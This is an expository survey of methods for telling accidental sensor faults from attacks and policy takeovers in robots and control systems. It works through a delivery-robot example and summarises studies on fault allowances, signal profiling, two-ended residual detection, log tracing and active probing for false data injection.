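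The result also depends on knowing what the agent is trying to achieve. Caplin and Martin analyse a case with two equally likely states and two prizes, and allow either prize to be the preferred one. Any data in which the person's choices differ between the two states then satisfy the condition under one of the two preferences. The robot with the inverted sensor would pass if the observer assumed that it wanted to hit obstacles. (Unknown goals cause further trouble when the observer has only behaviour to go on.)

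The robot violates the assumption that an agent correctly understands how its private information relates to the world. *Dynamic Random Subjective Expected Utility* (2018) relaxes this assumption by modelling an agent that may be wrong about that relationship but still reasons consistently about its information over time. Under the model's conditions, an analyst can detect that the agent is wrong and identify its bias. But the same bias may come from a wrong prior belief, imprecise observation of signals or some other habit of thought, so identifying it doesn't establish that a sensor caused it.

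### When the observer sees only the actions

The "no improving action switches" condition uses the state of the world on each occasion. *Revealed Information* (Doval, Eilat and colleagues, 2024) works out what can still be tested when the analyst sees only how often each action occurs. It describes which combinations of utility, prior belief and action frequencies some private information could explain.

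Suppose 20% of the robot's crossings are blocked and the payoffs are as before. A robot that uses its information well waits only when the road is at least as likely to be blocked as clear. At least half of its waits must then be at blocked crossings, so it can't wait at more than 40% of all crossings. The healthy robot waits at 24%, and one whose sensor gives random readings waits at 50%. The second robot exceeds the limit even though its policy is intact, so this version of the test has the same weakness as the one that uses states.

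### Judging a sequence of actions

Some behaviour looks foolish only because the observer sees the whole sequence at once. A robot that enters a side street and then backs out has wasted time, whether or not the street was blocked. But if its sensor first read "clear" and later read "blocked", each decision made sense when the robot made it.

de Oliveira and Lamba (2025), in *Rationalizing dynamic choices*, characterise which sequences of actions new information can justify. Their main example is a chief executive who can pay 1 to start a project and another 1 to finish it, with a return of 4 if conditions are good and nothing if they are bad. Investing once and then pulling back loses 1 in either case, so never investing would have been better. The sequence is still rational if the executive first received good news and then bad.

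To show that no information could justify a sequence, the analyst has to find a deviation rule, which is de Oliveira and Lamba's term for a plan that replaces the agent's intended actions with others, using only what the agent has intended so far. "Don't invest if you are going to pull back" isn't a valid rule, because the executive doesn't yet know whether they will pull back. "Never invest" is valid, but it gives up the profit of 2 when the project succeeds.

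Their first theorem is that a sequence is unjustifiable exactly when some deviation rule improves on it in every state and never makes any other sequence worse. In a second example, a firm can bet on one of two technologies now or wait. The right bet pays 5 and the wrong one 3, and waiting multiplies the payoff by δ, a number below 1. A firm that waits gets at most 5δ, while betting at once on a coin toss has an expected payoff of 4 whichever technology is better. Waiting therefore can't be justified when δ is below 0.8, whatever the firm hoped to learn.

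The analyst has to know the utility of every sequence of actions in every state, but not the agent's prior belief or its information. The model assumes that the agent's actions don't affect its information, which is not true of a robot that turns its camera to get a better view. De Oliveira and Lamba note that later work has extended the first theorem to such cases.

This first theorem allows for a faulty sensor, whereas "no improving action switches" does not. If the robot plans optimally for the sensor it believes it has, and never gets a reading it considered impossible, then the information it thinks it is getting justifies its actions, even if that information is false. The theorem allows any information, so a sensor fault alone can't produce a sequence that the theorem rules out. Such a sequence is therefore evidence against a pure sensor fault, much like a departure rate outside the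 range.

That conclusion requires an exactly optimal policy. The delivery robot goes 1% of the time when its sensor reads "blocked", and an occasional slip like this could produce an unjustifiable sequence without any intruder. The weighted-average test allows for such slips because it uses the agent's actual policy, but the observer has to know that policy. Linear programming finds the deviation rules too, so the choice between the methods depends mainly on whether the observer knows the agent's policy or its goals.

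Two further theorems use data from many decisions, one for action sequences recorded with the true states and one for action sequences alone. In the investment example, no more than two-thirds of firms can rationally invest and then pull back. Each of those firms loses 1 and each of the others gains at most 2, so if the share were higher, firms would do better not to invest at all. De Oliveira and Lamba stress that this limit assumes independent information. If every firm saw the same good news followed by the same bad news, all could rationally pull back.

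An unnoticed sensor fault can also break these limits. If the robot had the same payoffs as the firms, and its sensor always read "clear" at the entrance to a street and "blocked" halfway along, the robot would turn back on every trip. That rate is well above two-thirds, yet the robot would still be following its policy.

### Inferring the source of errors

These tests rule out explanations. *A Bayesian Approach to Identifying Representational Errors* (Ramakrishnan, Unhelkar and colleagues, 2021) describes the Generative Error Model, which instead estimates how much of an agent's bad behaviour comes from what it can't perceive. The model separates blind spots, which are features of the world that the agent doesn't observe, from execution noise, which covers mistakes the agent would make even with a correct view.

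The model describes how an action comes about in four steps:

1. The blind spots remove some features from the true state, and the agent observes the rest.
2. The agent fills in the missing features with an assumption, such as taking every object to be green.
3. With probability 1 − η, the agent takes the best action for the state it has assumed. Otherwise it acts at random.
4. The observer records the true state, the action and whether the action was an error.

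Bayes' rule then works backwards from the records to the probability of each combination of blind spots and noise level η.

Ramakrishnan and colleagues first tested this on a simulated agent in a 10-by-10 grid. The agent had to collect green objects and avoid red ones, but it couldn't see colour and treated everything as green. It also acted at random 10% of the time. After 100 observations, the model gave about 70% probability to the correct answer, that the agent could see its distance from the object but not the object's colour. Its noise estimate of 40%, the highest level available, was far too high, because a high noise level is consistent with almost any action.

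Estimating the noise was still useful. In a version of the test where the agent acted at random 30% of the time, a simpler model with the noise fixed at 1% could account for the random actions only as extra blind spots. The full model, which estimated the noise, recovered the true blind spot. An observer who assumes that the delivery robot almost never slips can make the same mistake and blame its sensor for errors that arise elsewhere.

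In the second test, people prepared dishes from memory in a mock kitchen. Each person studied a menu of three dishes for two minutes and then made 25 dishes, with brief chances to recheck the menu. The researchers left the salt and sugar unlabelled so that people couldn't tell them apart. About 24% of the 2,420 recorded actions were errors. Confusing salt with sugar caused about 7 percentage points of this, and other mistakes caused the remaining 17.

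The model identified the exact set of blind spots about 30% of the time, compared with 0.2% for a random guess. Its answer was still usually wrong in some respect, even though the researchers had narrowed the search by allowing at most three blind spots, all about which ingredient was in which place.

To use the method, the observer must know the true state, the best action in it, and which actions count as errors. Ramakrishnan and colleagues warn that even then, a consistent blind spot with little noise may fit the data about as well as no blind spot with a lot of noise. They recommend strong prior assumptions in such cases, so the diagnosis can depend heavily on what the observer already believed.

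The model also has no category for an intruder. Suppose an observer applied the same idea to the robot, with noise that picks each of the three actions equally often. If an intruder sent the robot off its route often enough to produce departures at 12% of crossings, the observer would need a noise level of about 34% to match that rate. An observer who considered only the departures would conclude that the robot was careless. The robot's waiting would give some warning of the mistake, because noise at that level should also make it wait at about 16% of clear crossings, whereas the intruder's diversions would leave that rate at about 6%.

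## Telling accidental sensor faults from attacks on sensors

The tests so far can distinguish a takeover from a sensor problem, but they can't determine whether the sensor problem is accidental. If an attacker forces the same false readings as a worn sensor would give, the likelihood ratio between the two explanations stays at 1 however much data the observer collects.

To get any further, the observer has to assume that accidents and attacks differ in some way. One plausible difference is that an attacker wants something. Suppose a month's log contains false "clear" readings at four blocked crossings, and the robot was carrying medicine each time, although medicine makes up only a fifth of its deliveries. If faults strike regardless of cargo, the probability that all four would occur during medicine deliveries is 0.2⁴, or 1 in 625. An attacker who targets only medicine deliveries would produce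 this pattern every time, so the evidence multiplies the odds of an attack by 625. If faults were a thousand times as common as such attacks before considering this evidence, the probability of an attack would rise to 38%.

That figure is only as reliable as the assumption about faults. If medicine travels in a heavy cooled box that tilts the camera, an accidental fault will also coincide with medicine deliveries. An observer who searches the log for any pattern, whether by customer, weather or time of day, will eventually find a striking one that is due to chance.

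Engineers more often make assumptions about how errors develop over time, which they can check without guessing what an attacker wants. The difficulty is that each common pattern has both accidental and deliberate causes:

| Error over time | Possible accident | Possible attack |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Brief, then gone | GPS receiver in a tunnel | Rare interference, to avoid notice |
| Constant offset | Physical damage or bad calibration | False signal with a fixed shift |
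| Frozen value | Low battery | Magnet held beside a compass |
| Slowly growing | Ageing part | False signal that drifts away from the truth |

Comparing several sensors helps but also requires assumptions. An accident often affects one sensor while nearby sensors work normally, whereas an attacker may corrupt several in a coordinated way. But snow can make both wheels of a robot slip at once, and some attackers can reach only one sensor.

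### Comparing the structure of two models

*An Approach for Detecting and Distinguishing Errors versus Attacks in Sensor Networks* (Basile, Gupta and colleagues, 2006) was an early attempt to tell accidental faults from attacks in networks of small sensors, using hidden Markov models.

A hidden Markov model describes a process whose state can't be observed directly, only through readings that depend on it. The model consists of the probability of starting in each state, the probability of moving from one state to another, and the probability of each reading given the state. For the delivery robot, the hidden state is the road, and the last set of probabilities describes the robot's sensor.

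Basile and colleagues use these models to describe how the environment changes, based on data free of errors and attacks, and how corrupted data behave. The structure of the models indicates the type of error or attack. They demonstrated the method on a month of readings from sensors on Great Duck Island, Maine.

Warriach, Aiello and Tei (2012), in *A Machine Learning Approach for Identifying and Classifying Faults*, set out a very similar analysis for accidental faults alone, using sensors in a laboratory building. For temperature, it runs as follows:

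1. Collect an hour of readings from the sensors and group them into typical states, such as 13, 17, 19, 22 and 24 °C.
2. Treat the state that matches the largest group of readings as the true one.
3. Find the state closest to the average of all the readings. This is the visible state, the overall picture that the network gives.
4. Over many hours, estimate one model that links true states to visible states and another that links true states to the readings of a suspect sensor.
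5. Compare the probabilities in both models with the patterns that known faults produce.

The gap between steps 2 and 3 exposes a fault. If nine sensors read 19 °C and a tenth is stuck at 122 °C, the average rises to about 29 °C, but the largest group stays at 19 °C.

A stuck sensor gives the same reading whatever the true state. One sensor in the laboratory read 122 °C at least 97% of the time in each of the five main temperature states. A sensor with a constant offset still gives a different reading for each state, but each reading is wrong. To check whether two true states produce separate readings, Warriach and colleagues multiply the probability of each reading in one state by its probability in the other, then add up the products. The sum is 0 if the two states never share a reading, and the researchers accept sums below 0.1 as close enough.

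For the robot's healthy sensor, the sum for "clear" and "blocked" roads is 0.95 × 0.05 + 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.095, which just passes. A sensor that a technician connected the wrong way round has the same sum, so the observer has to compare its readings with the true states to find the fault. A worn sensor that reads "clear" at half of all blocked crossings has a sum of 0.95 × 0.5 + 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.5, which fails.

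This kind of analysis can identify an attack only if the attack leaves a structure that accidental faults don't. An attack and a low battery can both make one true state appear as two visible states, so this structure isn't enough to identify an attack. An attacker who controls some of the sensors could make the network report heat that isn't there, while the other sensors still reveal the true temperature. When Warriach and colleagues put weak batteries into a few sensors, a true temperature of 19 °C appeared as 19 °C with probability 0.31 and as 122 °C with probability 0.69.

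Taking the largest group of readings as the truth is also a weakness. An attacker who controls that group decides what counts as true, and the working sensors will look faulty.

### An allowance for accidental errors

Park, Ivanov and colleagues considered the 2006 method unsuitable for their problem because it makes specific assumptions about the form or direction of faults and attacks. Their own method allows a wrong reading to take any value and limits only how often accidental faults can cause one. They presented it in *Sensor Attack Detection in the Presence of Transient Faults* (2015) and extended it in *Security of Cyber-Physical Systems in the Presence of Transient Sensor Faults* (2017).

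The method needs several sensors that measure the same quantity. Each reading y becomes an interval from y − ε to y + ε, where ε is the largest error expected in normal use. A reading is wrong if the true value lies outside its interval. Each sensor is allowed at most e wrong readings in any w consecutive ones. Park and colleagues call ε, e and w together a transient fault model, because a sensor that stays within these limits has only transient faults, which clear up without repair.

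The observer doesn't know the true value, so it compares sensors in pairs. If the intervals of sensors i and j don't overlap, meaning |y_i − y_j| > ε_i + ε_j, at least one reading is wrong. The observer counts these disagreements over the shorter of the two sensors' windows. If the count exceeds e_i + e_j, the sensors' combined allowance for wrong readings, at least one sensor has exceeded its own allowance.

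In an invented example, a robot measures its speed with a wheel counter, a GPS receiver and a radar. Each sensor has ε = 0.2 m/s, so two readings disagree when they are more than 0.4 m/s apart. Each sensor is also allowed one wrong reading in any five. The true speed is 1.0 m/s, but the observer doesn't know this.

| Round | Wheel counter (m/s) | GPS (m/s) | Radar (m/s) | Pairs that disagree |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
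| 1 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 0.9 | None |
| 2 | 1.6 | 1.0 | 1.1 | Wheel and GPS, wheel and radar |
| 3 | 1.0 | 1.7 | 1.0 | GPS and wheel, GPS and radar |
| 4 | 1.1 | 1.7 | 0.9 | GPS and wheel, GPS and radar |
| 5 | 1.0 | 1.8 | 1.0 | GPS and wheel, GPS and radar |

In round 2 a wheel slips. An older method, which Park and colleagues use for comparison, would raise an alarm at once. It assumes that at most a fixed number of sensors, here one, are wrong in any round, and finds the smallest interval that contains every point shared by at least two of the three sensors' intervals. In round 2 this fusion interval runs from 0.9 to 1.2 m/s. The wheel counter's interval, from 1.4 to 1.8 m/s, does not overlap it, so the older method treats the sensor as compromised. Under the new method, the slip uses up the wheel counter's allowance but raises no alarm.

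By round 4, the wheel counter and the GPS receiver have disagreed three times, one more than their joint allowance of two, so one of them has exceeded its own allowance, but the observer can't yet tell which. In round 5, the GPS receiver and the radar also reach three disagreements. If at most one sensor has exceeded its allowance, it must be the GPS receiver, because otherwise both the wheel counter and the radar would have exceeded theirs.

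The method would report an attack on the GPS receiver, but a damaged antenna could have produced the same five readings. Park and colleagues define an attacked sensor as one that has exceeded its allowance, and they say in the 2015 paper that they treat permanent faults and attacks the same way. So the method separates brief faults from everything that lasts longer. This keeps the robot from discarding its GPS receiver after every tunnel, but the observer still needs another way to decide between repair and isolation.

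### Tests on a ground vehicle

A manufacturer may supply the allowance, but Park and colleagues also show how to estimate it. They drove the LandShark, an unmanned electric vehicle, in straight lines at 1 m/s over grass, asphalt and snow. Its GPS receiver and two encoders, which measure the rotation of the left and right wheels, each supplied 2,400 speed readings at ten per second. For each possible ε, the researchers slid a window along the data and found the largest number of wrong readings in any one position.

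As ε shrinks, this number rises slowly at first, because only occasional large errors fall outside the interval, then steeply once ordinary noise falls outside too. Park and colleagues choose the values at the point where the rise steepens. For the GPS receiver and a window of 50 readings, that point was at an ε of 0.19 m/s, with 9 wrong readings allowed.

They then tested the method on 17 further runs of about 500 readings per sensor, adding simulated attacks to one sensor at a time. The table gives the share of checks that raised an alarm:

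| Data | Older method | Window of 10 | Window of 50 | Window of 200 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No attack | 0.06% | 0.64% | 0% | 0% |
| Constant error of 0.8 m/s | 62.7% | 99.7% | 100% | 100% |
| Random error from 0 to 0.8 m/s | 4.9% | 36.1% | 93.3% | 100% |
| Readings crafted to escape detection | 0% | 0.5% | 0% | 0% |

Longer windows gave better results because brief faults rarely fill them. Longer windows also slow detection, though Park and colleagues found the delay small. With a window of 50, the allowance is 11 for a wheel encoder and 9 for the GPS receiver, so the two must disagree 21 times before the alarm is raised, which takes at least 2.1 seconds from a clean record. With a window of 200, the left encoder and the GPS receiver must disagree 47 times, which takes at least 4.7 seconds.

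The crafted readings came from a simulated attacker who knew the other sensors' readings, which is possible when the sensors share a network inside the vehicle. The attacker chose values that made the fusion interval as wide as possible without standing out. Against this attack, the detectors did no better than chance, even when the researchers varied ε between 50% and 150% of its chosen value.

Attacks were harder to hide when there were more sensors. In 200 simulated systems, each with 15 sensors, seven of them under attack, some versions of the method could detect the crafted readings, probably because an attacker has to stay consistent with many more sensors. However, the researchers generated the uncompromised sensors' data to stay within their allowances, so the simulations don't test whether real sensors' data would stay within them.

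The experiments also don't show whether a detector can tell lasting accidental faults from attacks. The vehicle's accidental errors were brief ones such as tyre slip, and the lasting errors were attacks added by the researchers. So a detector could score 100% on these data and still mistake every permanently damaged sensor for an attacked one.

### When a fault exceeds the allowance

Park and colleagues prove that the method raises no false alarms if the allowances are correct. But an allowance can fail. If a loose connector spoils half of the GPS readings, for example, the receiver will disagree with each wheel encoder about 25 times in 50 readings, above the limit of 20. The method will classify the fault as an attack, even though it comes and goes like a transient fault. An ageing sensor can also gradually exceed the same limit without any tampering.

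A change of surroundings can have the same effect. Four minutes of driving in straight lines is a poor guide to how a GPS receiver behaves between tall buildings, and Park and colleagues recommend estimating a separate allowance for unfavourable places. Without one, an observer should expect false alarms when a delivery robot moves from the suburbs to the city centre. Making every allowance generous risks missing attacks, because the method can't detect any once e_i + e_j reaches the length of the shorter window for every pair of sensors.

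A shared cause can also make the method flag the wrong sensor. Suppose both of the LandShark's wheels slip on ice for several seconds. The two encoders report the same excessive speed, which disagrees with the GPS reading. An observer who assumes that at most one sensor has exceeded its allowance will conclude that it is the GPS receiver, the only one of the three giving the right speed.

### When an attacker stays within the allowance

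An attacker who knows how many wrong readings a sensor is allowed can send false readings up to that limit. The LandShark's GPS receiver, for example, may give 9 wildly wrong readings in any window of 50 without exceeding its limit. Park and colleagues accept that, however a fault is defined, an attacker can imitate one that fits the definition.

A small constant error can escape detection for a different reason. With a window of 50, the left encoder's ε is 0.195 m/s and the GPS receiver's is 0.19 m/s, so their intervals overlap until the readings are more than 0.385 m/s apart. If an attacker adds 0.3 m/s to every GPS reading and the encoder reads the true speed, the intervals always overlap. Every GPS reading is then wrong by the method's definition, but comparing pairs doesn't reveal it.

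The 2017 paper limits the harm from attackers who stay within the allowance instead of trying to detect them. In the invented case with three sensors, suppose every sensor stays within its allowance of one wrong reading in five. Two sensors can then be wrong in the same round at most once in any five rounds, because a second such round would make four wrong readings, and the three sensors are allowed only three in total. So at least four of the last five fusion intervals contained the true speed when the robot calculated them.

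The robot uses a model of its motion to carry the five intervals to the present, widening each one to allow for disturbances. It then takes the smallest interval that includes every point lying in at least four of them, which Park and colleagues call the filtered fusion interval. This interval is certain to contain the true speed as long as the allowances and the motion model hold, whether accidents or an attacker caused the wrong readings.

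That certainty makes the estimate less precise. For the LandShark with a window of 50, more than one sensor could in theory be wrong in 15 of the 50 rounds, though the highest count in the tests was 3. The filtered interval was 0.40 m/s wide on average when the researchers assumed that disturbances change the speed by at most 0.001 m/s per round, and 0.54 m/s wide when they raised this limit to 0.005 m/s. An interval that wide gives only a rough estimate of speed for a vehicle that drove at 1 m/s in training. But a robot that only needs to stay below a safe speed can use the upper end of the interval without knowing why a sensor was wrong.

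### Profiling the signals inside a robot

Many robots don't have several sensors for the same quantity. Two studies from the University of Greenwich instead compare each signal with its own past readings. In *Threat Evaluation Based on Automatic Sensor Signal Characterisation and Anomaly Detection*, Bezemskij, Anthony and colleagues (2016) built a wheeled robot and monitored 17 channels on it, covering physical measurements, such as the compass bearing, and computing ones, such as traffic on the internal network. The robot also carried ultrasonic distance sensors, pitch and roll sensors, and a thermometer on its power supply's heat sink.

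The robot had to drive along a corridor 28 metres long and 2 metres wide, with an uneven stone floor that kept pushing it off course. Each channel's profile had 11 characteristics, including the highest and lowest values, the standard deviation, the largest jump after smoothing and the number of spikes of various sizes. Five normal runs showed how far each characteristic could stray from its average.

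For the attack, the researchers held a magnet near the compass for 40 seconds. The bearing jumped when they applied or removed the magnet. In between, it was almost still, without the usual wobble of a degree or two from the uneven floor. Ten of the compass's 11 characteristics went beyond their learned limits. The number of small spikes, for example, differed from its average by 93%, compared with at most 24% in the learning runs.

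The deviations on all the channels summed to 46.3 for the learning data, 54.2 for a normal test and 113.7 for the attack. The gap is large, but it comes from a handful of runs in one corridor and a single kind of attack. The detector also could not establish that a person was holding the magnet, and a compass frozen by an electrical fault would lose its wobble too.

Bezemskij, Loukas and colleagues (2016), in *Behaviour-based anomaly detection of cyber-physical attacks on a robotic vehicle*, added two attacks through the robot's networks. In one, an outside intruder sent the robot copies of old data packets. In the other, a rogue device on the internal network copied packets and flooded the network with them. The researchers also gave less weight to characteristics that often leave their usual range in normal runs, so one that does so in four normal runs out of five has its weight reduced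 to 0.2.

They measured performance by the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that a randomly chosen attack case scores higher than a randomly chosen normal one. Random guessing would score 0.5 on this measure.

| Attack | Without weights | With weights |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Magnet near the compass | 0.938 | 1.0 |
| Old packets from outside | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Rogue device on the internal network | 0.406 | 0.875 |

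Without weights, the detector did worse than guessing on the rogue device. The weighted detector also raises an alarm when the total is unusually low, since a very quiet signal can be suspicious.

During the experiments, the robot began to raise many alarms when nobody was attacking it. Bezemskij and colleagues at first counted these as false, but then found that vibration from earlier runs had loosened the screws holding one of the wheels. They present this as support for their approach, and it does show that the profiles can reveal a problem nobody had planned for. However, loose screws and a rogue device both set off the alarm, so it indicates only that something is unusual.

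An attacker can also try to keep the profile normal. The replayed packets were easy to detect because they disturbed many channels at once. Bezemskij and colleagues expect lower detection rates if an attacker replays data from the same journey, since the copied signals would have nearly the right range and noise. False readings could even match the expected statistics exactly, and this kind of profile would then not detect them. According to the earlier study, several abnormal characteristics may also cancel out in the total.

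The total doesn't show which channels changed, and that information could help diagnose the cause. For example, a rogue device that floods the internal network raises the network's packet rate, while a loose wheel has no obvious way to do so.

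## Adding logs, second measurement points and active tests

Most of the tests so far use data collected at one place during the agent's normal work. When two causes produce the same data there, the observer can measure at a second place, compare records kept by different parts of the system, or change the agent's input and watch how it responds.

### Measuring at both ends of a network

Many machines receive their commands over a network from a control station. If an attacker on the network alters both the commands and the measurements sent back, the station has the original command and the altered measurement, while the machine has the altered command and the original measurement. Li and colleagues show that the effects of faults and network attacks are mixed together in the station's data but can be separated in the machine's data.

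A simplified example, without noise or delays, shows why. Suppose a station controls a robot's speed. A healthy robot's speed in metres per second is half the motor command, and the station sets the command to 4 minus twice the reported speed. Both rules hold only when the command is 2 and the speed is 1 m/s. Each rule gives a residual:

speed residual = reported speed − command / 2

command residual = command − (4 − 2 × reported speed)

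The table lists the command, then the reported speed, at each end. The command residual at the station is always 0 because the station follows its own rule.

| Event | Data at the station | Speed residual at the station | Data at the plant | Speed residual at the plant | Command residual at the plant |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Normal operation | 2, 1.0 | 0 | 2, 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Speedometer reads 0.4 too low | 2.4, 0.8 | −0.4 | 2.4, 0.8 | −0.4 | 0 |
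| Attacker subtracts 0.4 from the report | 2.4, 0.8 | −0.4 | 2.4, 1.2 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Attacker adds 1 to the command and subtracts 0.5 from the report | 2, 1.0 | 0 | 3, 1.5 | 0 | 2 |
| Attacker subtracts 0.8 from the command and 0.4 from the report | 2.8, 0.6 | −0.8 | 2, 1.0 | 0 | 0 |

The faulty speedometer and the altered report give the station identical data, so nobody there can tell which one is making the robot drive at 1.2 m/s. At the plant, the faulty speedometer produces a speed residual and no command residual, because the station responded correctly to the reading it got. The altered report produces a command residual and no speed residual, because the speedometer and the motor agree but the command is wrong for the speed that the speedometer measured.

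Li and colleagues describe this with two subspaces, which in the example are lines on a graph of speed against command. The image subspace contains every pair that a healthy robot could produce, so it is the line on which speed is half the command. The residual subspace contains the changes a fault causes once the controller has reacted to it. In the example, the command rises by 2 for every 1 m/s that the reported speed falls. Any change in the data combines movements along the two lines. At the plant, a fault moves the data along the residual line and a network attack moves them along the image line. At the station, both move the data along the residual line, so the two causes are hard to separate there. The full theory uses whole histories of commands and measurements instead of single pairs, and one state estimator supplies both residuals.

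Faults and attacks can also occur together. If the motor has weakened and an attacker alters the command, for example, both problems affect the size of the speed residual at the plant, but the command residual still responds only to the attack.

The fourth event in the table is a covert attack, in which the robot drives 50% too fast while the station's data look normal. Li and colleagues prove that an attack is undetectable at the station if and only if the false command and the speed change it hides form a pair in the image subspace. They also prove that any attack that changes the plant's behaviour is detectable, in principle, from the plant's data.

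The plant needs the station's target to calculate the command residual, because the target sets the constant 4 in the example. If the station raises the target and the plant still uses the old value, an ordinary change of speed will look like an attack. Li and colleagues assume in their method that the target is known or zero.

### One detector at each end

Xue and colleagues split the work between the two ends. The detector at the controller checks the speed residual, or its equivalent in other systems. The detector at the plant runs a copy of the controller, predicts the command and compares it with the one that arrived. Each raises an alarm when its residual is too large for ordinary noise, and the pair of results gives the diagnosis:

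| Alarm at the controller | Alarm at the plant | Diagnosis |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No | No | Neither fault nor attack |
| Yes | No | Fault |
| No | Yes | Stealthy attack |
| Yes | Yes | Fault and stealthy attack |

They tested the rule on a simulated drone. A covert attack set off only the alarm at the plant, a plant fault set off only the alarm at the controller, and an attack and a fault together set off both. The rule failed when a fault coincided with a replay attack, in which the attacker sends the controller old measurements from normal operation. The controller no longer received current data, so its alarm didn't go off and the rule indicated only an attack.

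Without noise, no attack that adds false signals to the two channels can evade both detectors. In the robot example, the false change in reported speed must be −0.5 times the false change in the command to pass the station's check and +0.5 times it to pass the plant's check, which is possible only if both changes are zero. Real detectors have to tolerate noise, so a small enough attack could still pass.

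An attacker can also mislead the rule without evading both alarms. Subtracting 0.4 from the report sets off both, and the rule diagnoses a fault plus an attack although nothing has broken. The last event in the speed table is worse. The false command cancels the station's reaction to the false report, so the robot drives normally and only the station's alarm sounds. The rule diagnoses a fault, and a technician replaces a working speedometer. Li and colleagues warn about attacks of this type, which target the diagnosis instead of the plant and can flood staff with false alarms and reduce production.

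Comparing the speed residuals at the two ends would expose this attack, because a real fault gives the same residual at both, whereas in the example the station has −0.8 and the plant has 0. But the comparison needs a channel that the attacker can't alter. Xue and colleagues designed their method to work without an extra channel, which would need to be secured and might give attackers more information.

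Both methods locate where the data changed, which is not always enough to identify the cause. A magnet held beside a compass corrupts the reading before the plant records it, so both methods would classify this sensor attack as a fault. A takeover of the station's software and a programming error there would both produce a command residual at the plant without any tampering on the network.

### Following a value through the logs

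The same idea works inside a single agent if its parts keep separate records. Ahsan and colleagues apply it to the software that manages small energy sources in a power grid. They use measurements from the field, the network packets that carried those measurements, and the log of the management program. Their method has six steps:

1. An incident report names the measurements that look wrong, and an analyst finds the program variables that hold them.
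2. Software traces each variable backwards to where its data entered the program, and forwards to where the program sends a command. This produces a graph of which values depend on which.
3. A second routine removes the less important points from the graph. In the first case study it cut 57 points to 41.
4. The analyst uses the recorded sequence of events to choose the path through the graph that matters for this incident.
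5. Software checks whether the three records agree and whether the values are unusual compared with past normal operation. It then follows the path and checks whether each value is what its inputs should have produced.
6. The analyst infers the cause from the results.

If all three records contain the same abnormal value and the program handled it correctly, the analyst concludes there was a fault. A mismatch between the field measurement and the packet suggests that someone injected false data on the way, which is a sensor attack. A value that changes unexpectedly inside the program suggests memory corruption, in which an attacker overwrites the program's working data. This counts as a takeover because it changes the commands that follow from a given reading.

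Ahsan and colleagues worked through five cases. The figures below are magnitudes of an electrical measurement, rounded to whole numbers:

| Case | True cause | Field measurement | Packet and program log | Calculations in the program | Diagnosis |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Fault | 1,972,302 | 1,972,302 | As expected | Fault |
| 2 | False data injection | 1,156,740 | 1,430,308 | As expected | False data injection |
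| 3 | Memory corruption | Normal | Normal | Reactive power is wrong | Memory corruption |
| 4 | Memory corruption | 1,243,590 | 1,243,590 | Active power is wrong | Memory corruption |
| 5 | Fault, with an altered packet | 1,972,302 | 1,896,739 | As expected | False data injection |

In case 1, the measurement was outside the range of past values. In case 2, the false value was only moderately unusual, so the disagreement between the records was much stronger evidence than the value. In case 3, an analyst with only the field measurements would have found nothing wrong. In case 4, the three records agreed on a somewhat unusual value, which is the same pattern as the fault in case 1. Only the check inside the program showed that the active power no longer followed from the measurement.

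Case 5 is the one the method misclassified. A real fault produced an abnormal measurement, but an attacker slightly altered the packet that carried it. The records no longer agreed, so they matched the pattern for false data injection instead of the pattern for a fault. The diagnosis was partly right, since someone had tampered with the packet, but it missed the fault that caused the failure. Staff who acted on it would look for an intruder while the broken equipment stayed in service. The method would handle this case better if it could report two causes at once.

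A diagnosis of "fault" can also include deliberate tampering. The diagnosis requires only that the records agree and the program behaves correctly, so it would be the same if an attacker corrupted the sensor before the first record. It would also be the same if an intruder could alter all three records consistently, although that is harder if different people control them.

The five cases illustrate the reasoning but don't measure how often it succeeds. Ahsan and colleagues created the event sequences themselves, and an analyst must use judgement to decide both the path and the final cause. They report no accuracy figures and plan to build a larger benchmark with an industry partner. The method also needs complete logs and a history of normal values. Gaps in the packet records can hide the decisive disagreement, but small clock errors matter less because the method uses only the order of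 events.

For the delivery robot, the equivalent records would be the camera's stored image, the reading that reached the policy and the command that reached the wheels. If the image clearly shows an obstacle and the policy received "clear", something went wrong between the lens and the policy. A person can establish this by looking at the image, without knowing how the robot usually behaves.

### Choosing actions that expose a bad sensor

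An agent with several sensors can test them while it works. *Active Bayesian Inference for Robust Control under Sensor False Data Injection Attacks* describes a method called LASE-AD, which continually updates the probability that each sensor is under attack and stops using suspect sensors. The test system is a simulated cart that has to balance a pole. A wheel encoder and a camera both feed the estimate of the cart's position, while the encoder and a motion sensor both feed the estimate of its speed. If the anomaly detector raises alerts for position and speed together, the encoder is the likely cause because it feeds both estimates.

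At each step, LASE-AD multiplies the previous odds that a sensor is under attack by the likelihood ratio of the current alerts, averaging over the possible states of the other sensors. Suppose a sensor is the only one feeding some part of the estimate, and the detector raises a false alert 5% of the time and misses 30% of attacks. One alert multiplies the odds of an attack by 0.70 / 0.05 = 14, which raises a probability of 1% to 12%. A second independent alert raises it to 66%. Alerts often come in runs, so LASE-AD uses different error rates depending on whether the previous step had an alert.

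When the alerts leave two explanations about equally likely, LASE-AD makes two estimates of the state, one with all the sensors and one without the suspect. It then chooses the control input that gives the largest Kullback–Leibler divergence between the measurements predicted from each estimate. This divergence is the average evidence that one more measurement would provide. The input must keep the system safe under both estimates.

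Suppose a robot's wheel counter indicates 1.0 m/s and its other sensors indicate 1.5 m/s. If the robot drives straight, its turn rate is zero at either speed, so a gyroscope can't help determine which is right. With a wheelbase of 0.5 m and the front wheels turned about 11 degrees, the robot would turn at 0.4 radians per second at the lower speed and 0.6 at the higher one. If the gyroscope's noise has a standard deviation of 0.1 radians per second, one reading provides an average of 0.2² / (2 × 0.1²) = 2 nats of evidence for the correct speed. A sharper turn that doubled the gap between the two turn rates would provide 8 nats.

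This works because the effect of steering depends on the robot's speed. If an input had the same effect in every state, it would shift both predictions equally and leave the gap between them unchanged. After a probe, LASE-AD updates the odds of an attack with a likelihood ratio that it approximates from the two predictions.

Probing diverts the system from its task, so LASE-AD does it only when the probability of an attack lies between two thresholds. The argument for this rule comes from a simpler problem, in which an agent chooses at each step between an inaccurate test that uses few resources and an accurate one that uses more, before deciding whether an attack is under way. The gain from the accurate test is largest when the probability of an attack is intermediate.

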